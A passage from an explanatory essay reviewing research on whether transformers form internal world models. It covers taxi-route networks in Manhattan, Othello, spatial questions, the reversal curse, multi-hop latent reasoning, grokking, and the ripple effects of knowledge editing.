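The network trained on random walks did best, but half the time it still treated the same place differently depending on how the taxi had got there. It was nearly perfect at telling different places apart, which a companion test measured by checking whether a network accepts different continuations at each.

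Vafa and colleagues had this network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then drew a map of the streets the routes implied. They used real streets wherever they could and invented one only when a route made no sense without it. The map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a check, they also drew a map from correct routes to which they had added random errors at the network's error rate, and that map was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

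### Looking for the map inside the network

Even with a perfect map, a tourist may try to turn into a wall if she is wrong about which corner she is on, so her directions alone can't show whether the map or her sense of location is at fault. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside Vafa's random-walk network to find out which of the two caused its errors.

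The researchers first averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average. This gave each intersection its own direction in the space of possible activity. To read the taxi's position during a new ride, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current activity. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time.

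They also looked for the streets by training a probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection the taxi would reach if it went that way, including turns it did not take. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. In another test, the researchers inserted the direction representing one intersection and fed in a move. For 76.6% of streets, the direction representing the correct next intersection grew most.

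The researchers next tested whether the network uses this information. Suppose a taxi is one block south of its destination, so the right move is north. In an edit they call teleportation, they subtract the direction that represents the taxi's current intersection and add the direction that represents the intersection one block west of the destination. If the network uses the edited position, it should now go east. In 200 such scenes, the network chose the move that suited the new position 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used random intersections. Across the whole map, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94% of the intersections they could test.

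The network uses the position to determine which turns are legal. To choose among them, it uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circular pattern in the activity that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi went that way, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

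Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network meets both of Shea's conditions, since its internal structure matches the streets and it uses that match. Their evidence is strongest for single intersections and the moves that connect them. A probe can also read latitude and longitude very accurately from the directions that represent intersections, but they don't show that the network uses this layout. The two mechanisms they found favour legal turns that lead roughly towards the destination, but neither works out a complete route in advance. The network therefore does less than a person can do with a map, though much more than you would expect from Vafa's drawing.

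### Why a network with a good map gets lost

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal turns to superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activity has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. The network has directions for 4,516 intersections, but 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variation among them, so the directions can't all be at right angles. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages only 48 degrees.

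If the activity has strength s along one direction, it also has strength s × cos θ along any direction at an angle θ to it. For the nearest neighbour, the cosine averages about 0.67. Suppose the network marks the true intersection with a strength of 509, the level to which the researchers raise it in their repairs. The nearest neighbour then has a strength of about 340 even without an error, so noise would have to exceed the difference of 169 to make the neighbour stronger. In one common kind of error, the signal has weakened to about 244. The difference is then only 81, so less noise can make the network put the taxi in the wrong place.

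Many of these slips are harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is usually legal at the true one too. The network also tracks several recent positions and can use them to recover its current position. Its memory is thus geometric in a sense, but it groups intersections more by their legal turns than by their locations. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) finds a similar bias in Othello networks and attributes it to the part of training that directly rewards features useful for predicting the next move.

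Errors become serious when a taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. This almost never happened in training, where half of the rides started within about nine moves of their destination. In the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map, the typical distance was 32 moves. In rides like these, 5.4% of states had at least 60 moves made and 20 to go, but 57% of the rides that went wrong did so in those states. The random errors in Vafa's check did not cluster in this way, which may partly explain why they distorted the map less.

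The same-state test has a similar problem. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes, yet 94 pairs failed the test. They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.17 for destinations more than 60 moves away, although the network still almost always represented the correct intersection when the continuation began. A low score can therefore mean that the network loses track of its location later in the ride. A high score can also mislead, because the network can accept the same wrong continuations after both routes. Early in the training of a similar network, the score reached 0.40 while only 2% of its rides stayed on real streets.

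If the network makes errors because it loses track of the taxi, then giving the network the taxi's true location should reduce them. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction that represents the true intersection to the network's activations.

| Test | Before | With the position strengthened | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
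| Rides that reach the destination despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Same-state score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The detours here were harsher than Vafa's random ones. Three times out of four, the researchers forced the taxi to take the legal turn the network rated least likely. Even with constant help, more than a quarter of these rides failed. Some failures have little to do with position. In a larger run of the same test, 10.7% of rides ended because the network stopped somewhere other than the destination, and Beckmann and colleagues found a separate signal that makes it stop early on long rides. The help may also have been too weak, since the researchers added it at only one layer and with a fixed strength. The experiment shows that poor tracking of position causes some, but not necessarily most, of the failures on detours.

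A network can use an equally crowded map more reliably than Vafa's does. This partly answers another possible objection, that the fault lies in a map whose places blur into one another rather than in the network's sense of location. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks on the same random walks, with 48 layers like Vafa's but only 384 dimensions instead of 1,600. In one of them, the intersections were about as crowded as in Vafa's network and a little harder to edit, yet it mistook its position about a third as often and reached the destination on 77.5% of rides with detours. It had also trained on the data six times, while Vafa's network had trained on it once, and this extra training may be the only reason it was more reliable.

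Unlike the London taxi driver with hippocampal damage, Vafa's random-walk network has nearly all the streets but sometimes loses its place among them.

### Shortest routes leave a poorer map

Vafa's verdict holds up much better for the two networks that learned from shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues gave them the same tests.

| Measure | Shortest | Shortest, with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
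| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersections that a probe predicts correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when the researchers set the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |
| Rides that reach the destination despite detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

These networks have no reliable map. They head in roughly the right direction and can reproduce efficient routes, but they can't recover once a detour takes them off the usual path. One of them found the shortest route 97% of the time, so its excellent performance on the task it learned didn't show that it had a good map.

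The low figures in the first row depend partly on the method. When Beckmann and colleagues trained a probe on the shortest-route network instead of using averages, it read the position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for averages. The probe's accuracy was close to the 91% that Vafa's team had found. But edits using the probe's directions moved the taxi successfully in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averages. The network therefore contains much of the information about position, but the probe was less effective than averages at changing what the network does, despite reading the position more accurately.

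The amount of data does not explain the difference. The network that learned traffic routes was the same size as the random-walk network and processed more tokens during training, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion. But the two networks learned from different kinds of routes. A taxi on a random walk reaches the same corner from many directions and leaves it in many ways, so knowing which turns are possible there helps the network predict the next one, whatever route the taxi took. On shortest routes, the origin, the destination and the turns so far may be enough to predict the next turn.

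The Othello networks show the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained one network on random games and another on championship games, in which people were trying to win. Vafa's team found that the random-game network scored 0.98 on the same-state test and the championship network scored 0.00. When they replaced a tenth of the moves with other legal ones, the random-game network still completed 97% of games legally and the championship network only 5%. The amount of data may matter here, because there were 20 million random games for training and only about 112,000 championship games.

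*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared exploration with planning in a simpler setting. The places in each four-by-four grid had new, random two-letter names, so a network had to learn each map from its context. One network learned to continue random walks. Another received a walk through all 16 places and learned to give the shortest path between two of them.

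The researchers tested whether a network had turned the walk into a map by erasing its activity for all the earlier direction words, such as "NORTH" and "EAST", at one layer after another. A network that still needs those words to work out its position should fail. The exploring network failed at almost every loop of four or more steps when they erased the activity in early layers, but succeeded every time when they erased it from the eighth layer onwards. By then it apparently represented its position independently of the steps that led there. In the planning network, accuracy rose only gradually from layer to layer, which suggests that this network kept using the direction words throughout.

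The exploring network also handled new situations better. It predicted 98.3% of steps correctly on larger, five-by-five grids, while the planning network found only 3.6% of paths from one edge to the other. But the exploring network used more than one method. After only two or three steps, it mostly relied on the fact that any step can be reversed, and its accuracy was 100%. Accuracy fell to 71% after about 11 steps and rose above 96% after 30, when the network had presumably seen enough of the grid to use a map.

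Baumgartner and colleagues also trained the planning network further, with random walks as its context, to see whether it could acquire a map later. It handled new grids better, but still depended on the direction words in the same way. This was only one attempt, with small grids and a small network. The exploring and planning networks also had different tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the routes from the effect of the tasks. Still, together with the Manhattan results, it is good evidence that a network forms a usable map when its training data show many ways in and out of each place.

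### One map for several tasks

A network that uses a map for one task may have a separate map for another. *MetaOthello* (2026) tests this with networks that learned more than one version of Othello. Edits based on a probe for one version also worked for another, so the network was using the same map of the board for both. Where the rules differed, a small part of the network determined which to apply.

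This sharing had limits. When two versions of the game had many legal openings in common, the network kept track of both possible boards until it was clear which game it was in. With another version, which the paper calls DelFlank, it settled on the classic game early. When a sequence of moves was legal in both classic and DelFlank, probes read the classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. According to the paper, training rewards a network for keeping both boards only if it often has to choose between them. Networks therefore seem to develop a unified model where it is necessary for prediction.

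Results for general-purpose language models are more mixed. Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about which of three people sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements determined all the seats. The researchers then gave it two different sets of statements that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further statements were consistent with each set. GPT-4 gave the same answers for both sets in only 21% of cases, even though it could write out its reasoning. Missing facts can't explain the failures, because all the facts were in its context. However, the test is strict, since one disagreement over five further statements counts as a failure, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

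*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* tested smaller models on three kinds of spatial question: where two objects are relative to each other, which way someone faces after several turns, and where a series of movements ends. The models had to answer with a single token, without written reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 49%, 28% and 62% of the English questions right. A linear probe could read some information about positions from the model's middle layers, but much less from its last ones.

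The model did use some of this information. When the researchers replaced activity in its middle layers with activity from a different series of movements, its answers shifted towards the place where those movements would have ended. But only 12% to 18% of the internal features they identified were shared between kinds of question. The model seems to handle the three kinds largely separately, whereas a person would normally use the same mental map of a room for all of them.

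The study's evidence that spatial information is only weakly tied to answers has other possible explanations. Llama-3-8B got no more than 4% of the questions right in any language, far below chance for multiple-choice questions, so it probably failed to answer in the required format. Yet the probe recovered positions from it about as well as from Qwen. The test's format can therefore create a gap between what a model represents and what it answers. The drop in the last layers doesn't prove that a model makes little use of positions either, because a position is no longer needed once the model has used it to choose an answer.

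People can fail such tests too. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, gave 13 language models written descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of English questions about single objects, but only about 23% of those that required it to take a different viewpoint. Written reasoning raised its score on the viewpoint questions by 32 points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16. In a pilot study, people who read the same kind of descriptions got none of the hard viewpoint questions right in any of the eight languages. Pan and colleagues think the scenes are too much to hold in mind from text alone. We wouldn't conclude from this that people have no mental map of a room, so the models' low scores on these questions are weak evidence that the models lack one.

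## Can a language model combine facts it learned separately?

The networks that learned Othello or the streets of Manhattan trained on millions of overlapping examples from one small domain. A language model may learn from one document who a woman married and from another where her husband was born, with nothing in either text to connect them. Whether it can combine two such facts depends heavily on whether it can write out the steps before answering.

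### Facts that work in only one direction

The simplest inference from a fact is to reverse it. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models could not do this with facts from their training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They worded each fact in 30 ways but always kept the name and the description in the same order.

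| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the name had come first in training, GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one, so the fact had left no detectable trace in the other direction. Larger versions did no better. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it knew that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. (Rats with hippocampal damage also failed when they had to use a learned pair in reverse.)

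A lookup table of the kind described earlier would behave in just this way. Suppose a network stores the pair A–B by adding the term Φ(A)Φ(B)ᵀ to its matrix W. If every code has length 1 and different codes are nearly at right angles, then

score(A, B) = (Φ(A) · Φ(A)) × (Φ(B) · Φ(B)) = 1

score(B, A) = (Φ(B) · Φ(A)) × (Φ(B) · Φ(A)) ≈ 0

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified network, in which training on one direction leaves the weights for the other at zero. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the curse arises because each training update makes B more likely after A, while nothing in training raises the probability of A after B. The simplest geometric memory would not have this problem, because Φ(A) · Φ(B) is the same in both orders. The reversal curse is therefore a sign that models store many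 facts of this kind as a list.

Researchers soon found that these 2023 results depend on the training method. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, answered about 80% of reversed questions, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved models' answers to reversed questions by training them on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and are less prone to the problem.

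A model may get better at answering in both directions while still storing each direction as a separate fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several of these methods and found that they worked only if training explicitly made the model predict A as well as B. They found little sign inside the networks of a single representation that served both directions. The evidence suggested two separate entries, like a metro passenger's list that includes both "Central is next to Market" and "Market is next to Central".

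### Two lookups in one pass

To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find the song's performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity because he links the two facts and the sentence doesn't mention him. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced both lookups through the layers of several models. They copied a model's internal activity at one word into a second prompt, which led the model to describe what that activity represented, and noted which name it wrote.

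In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity (here Lennon, at the word "Imagine") first appeared in layer 8 on average for questions of this type. The information then moved to the last word of the question, where the final answer appeared around layer 17. Even for questions the model got right, the method found the bridge entity at the earlier word in only about half of cases.

This order is a problem because text passes through each layer only once. Suppose the early layers hold the fact about Lennon's marriage, but the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 15. By then it has passed the layers that could have supplied his wife's name. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that models got wrong even though they had stored both facts. They took activity from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and let the model continue from there, so that it could use the early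 layers again. In up to 66% of cases, this produced the right answer for at least one choice of layers. That figure is generous because they tried many choices, but it shows that many of the failures occurred because the model identified the bridge entity too late.

Longer questions don't fit this pattern as well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used a similar method on questions with up to four steps. When Llama 3 8B answered four-step questions correctly, the final answer appeared around layer 4, slightly before the first bridge entity. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers pick out the answer, so the model may partly guess the answer before it has worked out the intermediate steps. They did not see this reversal in two-step questions.

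A model may answer a two-step question correctly without combining two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The correct answer is the United States, but a model might give it because her name and that country often appear together, or because it is a common answer. Biran and colleagues removed some such cases by also asking an incomplete version of the question, such as "the spouse of Imagine", and dropping the question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono". But nobody can search a large model's entire training data for every possible shortcut.

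### Two new facts that a model can't join

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided shortcuts by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on questions and answers about 693 fictional couples. One training example might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training also included the two-step question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, both with and without written reasoning. They then asked the two-step question about the other 243 couples.

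The models had learned the separate facts, and they did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, all four performed at chance. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did not even give the correct city a higher probability than a random city. Similarly, Pajkert's patients with hippocampal damage remembered both pairs but could not link the items indirectly.

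The failure doesn't seem to come from the second fact being stored in too early a layer. If facts were spread evenly through the network, the two would be in the right order about half the time, and the models should have answered about half of the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed at chance. They suspect that the network represents "Hay" differently in the two facts. In the first, it is an output that the model learns to produce after "Russ", and in the second, it is an input that leads to "Showing". The result of the first lookup may therefore be unable to start the second.

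In two slightly different versions of the experiment, Llama did answer some of the questions correctly without written reasoning. In one, both facts had appeared in the same training document, so the model might have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing. In the other, both facts were in the prompt, among facts about ten other couples.

Llama could also join a new fact to an old one. The researchers taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was, say, Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, such as who created Scala. If it could always combine facts it knew, it should have answered about 0.99 × 0.65 = 64% of the two-step questions correctly, but it answered roughly 20%. These are averages over 17 sets of facts, so the comparison is rough, but Llama seems to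 have combined the facts only about a third of the time when it knew both. Because the people were fictional, a shortcut can't explain the correct answers.

### Inference after very long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* whether more training would help. They built a world of 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 facts, each linking one entity to another by one of 200 relations. A network learned all of these facts, along with two-step conclusions that followed from 95% of them, with 7.2 conclusions for every fact in that group. Training on Balesni's couples had included only one two-step question for every two facts.

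After about 14,000 steps of training, the network had learned the training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new conclusions had never exceeded 9.2%. Most developers would have stopped there, but Wang and colleagues kept training the network, and its accuracy on new conclusions approached 100% after about 50 times as much training. Researchers call this late success grokking.

The likely reason is that chaining facts takes less storage than memorising conclusions. Memorising everything requires an entry for each of the 40,000 facts and roughly 274,000 conclusions. Chaining requires at most 80,000 entries, because the network needs no more than two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers for the first step and one in the upper layers for the second. Training slowly favours the solution that needs less storage. When the researchers raised the number of conclusions per fact to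 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new conclusions before it had finished learning the training data.

The other 5% of facts had appeared in training only on their own. The network could recall them, but it never learned to chain two of them, even after 2 million training steps. Training leads the network to store a second copy of a fact only if the fact serves as the second step of an inference. These facts never did, so the upper layers had no copy to look up. Even a network that had learned the rule could therefore apply it only to facts that training had already used in inferences.

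Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated this experiment but also mixed the two groups of facts. They compared an ordinary network with a looped one, which passes its activity through the same layers twice.

| Which facts had appeared in two-step training examples? | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Succeeds | 100% |
| Only the second | Succeeds, but later in training | 97% |
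| Only the first | Near chance | 97% |
| Neither | Near chance | 84% |

Whether the ordinary network succeeds depends entirely on the second fact. Zhang and colleagues found that when it answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers convert it into output, so the upper layers don't learn to look up that fact. In a looped network, the second lookup uses the same layers as the first, so one copy of each fact is enough. Looping also helped with real facts in ordinary language, though a looped network similar to Llama got only 62% of questions right when neither fact had appeared in a two-step example. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which also studied networks that reuse layers, found that a network could succeed after long training and still not apply the same method to new facts as expected.

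The second row of the table may explain why Llama could work out who created a fictional person's favourite programming language. The fact about the person was new, but Llama's original training data probably included facts about Scala or Python in many contexts, some of which used them as the second step of an inference. Balesni and colleagues leave the question open. The path-star networks joined far more than two separately learned links, but their task was easier in one respect because every link expressed the same relation and all the links formed a single graph.

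### Newer models do better

Most of these experiments used small or old models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested stronger models on real facts that are unlikely to appear together, and required them to answer without written reasoning. One question was which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.)

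| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-step questions. The two newer models in the table did best when the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, which add no information but give the network more tokens to process before it answers. Without them, Gemini's score on three-step questions was 18%. Gemini's developers don't let users turn off its written reasoning, so Greenblatt had to work around it, and he acknowledges a small chance that the model sometimes still reasoned in text he couldn't see. All three models are now at least a year old.

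Models are better at retrieving two facts in parallel than one after the other. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when it had to add two numbers from memory, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it was right only 36% of the time. Similarly, Wang's network learned to compare two entities even when their facts had never appeared in a comparison during training. In the addition and comparison tasks, neither lookup depends on the other, so both can happen in the same layers.

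### The unnamed city

The most striking success came from a different kind of task. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on statements about the distances and directions between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. There were about 5,000 statements on each place. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no single statement gave the location.

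The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, with no written reasoning and none of the statements in the prompt. On average, GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time. It also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, though nothing in the new training data concerned food. GPT-3.5 had combined thousands of separate measurements and connected them to what it already knew about the city, and GPT-4 performed even better.

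Success varied with the task, the wording of the question, and the copy of the model. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on the inputs and outputs of unnamed mathematical functions. The models could often write out a simple function such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. When they had to apply one newly learned function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. This task is the closest to Balesni's, because both pieces of knowledge were new.

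The city experiment may have worked, and the one with couples failed, because training rewarded making the connection only in the first. Once a network works out that City 50337 is Paris, it can predict every other distance from that city more accurately, so each new example pushes it towards the same conclusion. Linking Russ to Showing does not help a network predict either fact it learns about them. The model in the city experiment also already had a good map of the world's cities, so it only had to place City 50337 on that map. Many facts offer neither advantage. *EpiK-Eval* (2023), a test of whether models consolidate what they learn, found that they struggled with questions whose answers depended on several training documents.

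### The same facts in the context

Berglund's models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied this difference more systematically with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave the model the same facts either through further training or as documents in its context. It reversed the facts almost perfectly when Berglund's entire set of celebrities was in the context, but its accuracy was near zero after training on them.

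They also replaced the words in a large body of knowledge about animals and objects with nonsense. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The documents might say that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and they tested whether the model would conclude that gruds are rony. The model generally did better with the documents in its context, both on these inferences and on reversals. But context helped very little when the documents gave only the larger category an animal belonged to and the model had to infer everything else from that.

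The trained model reversed some of these facts, unlike those about the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues think that related facts helped. If the documents say that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, a model can connect eagles with birds through their wings as well as through the direct statement. The reversal curse may therefore be worst for isolated facts, such as the name of an actor's mother.

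The same sentence is more useful to a language model in the prompt than in its training data. When facts are in the prompt, the network's attention layers can move information between them and the question, so the model can combine them as the question requires. During training, before any question is asked, the network adjusts its weights to predict the next words of one document, and it may store the fact only in a form that suits that purpose. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) supports this explanation. Models that learned a fact from varied examples, including paraphrases and questions, applied it and combined it with other facts better than models trained repeatedly on the same sentence.

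To improve training, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents in its context and write down inferences that linked them, then added these inferences to the training data. A model trained on this larger set did as well as the one with the documents in its context, and in many cases better. The connections were now in the trained model's weights, but only because a model had first worked them out in text.

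Putting facts in the prompt does not always work better than training on them, though. In the city experiment, GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the statements in its prompt than after training on thousands. Models also have to learn to combine facts in their prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), models with 8 billion weights read three people's birth years and were told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. They then had to give the birth year of one of the second three without written reasoning. The best type of model was right only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess among the three years, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. These models had trained on a trillion tokens but had not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Allen-Zhu recommends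 including examples of reasoning much earlier in training.

### Writing out the steps

Written reasoning lets a model copy facts from its weights into its context. When Balesni's models could write out their steps, they first wrote that Russ is married to Hay. The word "Hay" then entered the network again at the first layer, as it had in the training examples about Hay's birthplace. It no longer mattered how late in the network the first lookup had finished, or whether the network represented Hay differently as an output and as an input. In a sense, the written text does the same job as the loop in Zhang's networks, and a model can repeat the process as many times as it needs.

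In 2024, models could not link a spouse to a birthplace without writing out the steps, but their successors can help to build very long chains of inferences in writing. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release. Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Every step in such a proof has to follow from definitions or earlier results, so one faulty step would have made it fail. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish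 line". The proof doesn't show whether the facts were already joined in Claude's weights.

A model has to retrieve a fact before it can write it down. If GPT-4 could reason at length about who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it might list famous actors and recall each one's mother. This would work if it thought of Tom Cruise, because it can name his mother when given his name, but her name doesn't lead it to him. Wang and colleagues found a related problem in a task that required a long search through many facts. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly even with written reasoning and a tool to retrieve relevant facts, while a small network trained on the facts for a very long time was almost always right. Today's models are much better at long searches, but they still need a way to find the first fact.

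A model also learns to retrieve a fact separately from learning the fact itself. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) kept the training on new facts the same and varied what the model had learned beforehand about other facts, some of them false or about a different relation. This earlier training affected which kinds of request could later bring out the new facts. A model might therefore know every fact it needs for an argument and still leave out a step because nothing it has written so far leads it to retrieve the missing fact. This is especially likely when nobody has asked about the connection, as with continental drift in Wentworth's example of the map in pieces.

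## If one fact is changed, do related answers change too?

Suppose someone who knows Paris well learns that the Louvre has moved to Rome. She will expect to travel to Italy to see the Mona Lisa, without being told so, and will still look for the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Revising one fact in a model tests whether its knowledge is connected in this way. If it is, whatever depends on that fact changes too, and everything else stays the same. If the model's facts are separate, it might say that the Louvre is in Rome and then recommend a hotel by the Seine to someone visiting the museum, much as Mrs. T could repeat a sentence but do little with it.

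| Question | Answer after the move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Louvre in? | Italy | Rome is in Italy |
| Which river runs through the Louvre's city? | The Tiber | This is a fact about Rome |
| Which city is the Mona Lisa in? | Rome | The painting hangs in the Louvre |
| Where is the Musée du Louvre? | Rome | It is the same museum |
| Who designed the Louvre's glass pyramid? | Still I. M. Pei | The designer does not depend on the city |
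| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Still Paris | Only the Louvre moved |

Some consequences of changing a fact are unclear. If the Louvre had always been in Rome, for example, French kings might or might not have lived there. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) gives the example of a different law of gravity, which might change the length of the year unless something else kept it the same. A fair test therefore asks only about direct consequences, or provides enough background to determine the others.

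### Editing a fact in the weights

Researchers can change a fact by altering a model's weights directly, which they call knowledge editing. One well-known method, rank-one editing, treats a weight matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. Let k be the list of numbers that represents the Louvre, and v the output that W gives for it, which leads the model to say "Paris". The method finds another output, v*, that leads to "Rome", and changes the matrix so that k produces v*. The simplest way to do this is

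W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (k · k)

For k itself, the new term adds v* − v, which turns v into v*. For any other input q, it adds (v* − v) × (k · q) / (k · k). That is zero if q is at right angles to k, and it grows as the two overlap. (Methods in actual use add safeguards for other stored facts.)

The edit therefore spreads according to how much the lists of numbers overlap, regardless of how the facts are logically connected. If the model stores the Mona Lisa's city under an input that barely overlaps with k, the edit won't reach it. But a question about the glass pyramid also involves the Louvre, so the edit may disturb an answer that should stay the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal space.

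### Consequences that did not follow

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested how far such edits spread. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated questions about each edit's consequences, up to two steps from the edited fact. They also asked about facts that the edit should have left unchanged. To be fair to the editing methods, they counted only edits that had succeeded in changing the fact itself, and only questions whose original answers the model had known.

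The table gives results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Besides rank-one editing, it covers MEMIT, an extension for editing many facts at once, and MEND, which trains a second network to compute the changes.

| Type of question | Rank-one editing | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows by a logical rule, like the Louvre's country | 27% | 29% | 39% |
| Needs a fact about the new answer, like the river | 38% | 35% | 17% |
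| Reaches the edited fact through something else, like the Mona Lisa | 38% | 39% | 14% |
| Should not change, like the pyramid's designer | 38% | 39% | 34% |

The last row may be the most damaging, because the model knew those answers before the edit. The methods did well only when the question used another name for the same subject, where they were at least 87% accurate in every setting.

In a sample of failures after rank-one editing of LLaMA, a larger model, the model gave its original answer only about a fifth of the time. It declined to answer in 45% of cases, and the rest of its answers were wrong or irrelevant. Facts about well-known subjects were harder to revise. On questions whose answers follow from the edited fact by a logical rule, rank-one editing of another model, GPT-J, scored 54% for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have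 more facts connected to them.

The researchers also tried starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, without changing the model's weights. For LLaMA, this beat rank-one editing by 29 percentage points on average. With this method, GPT-3 answered only 31% to 69% of the logical questions correctly, depending on the set of facts, and it often declined to answer.

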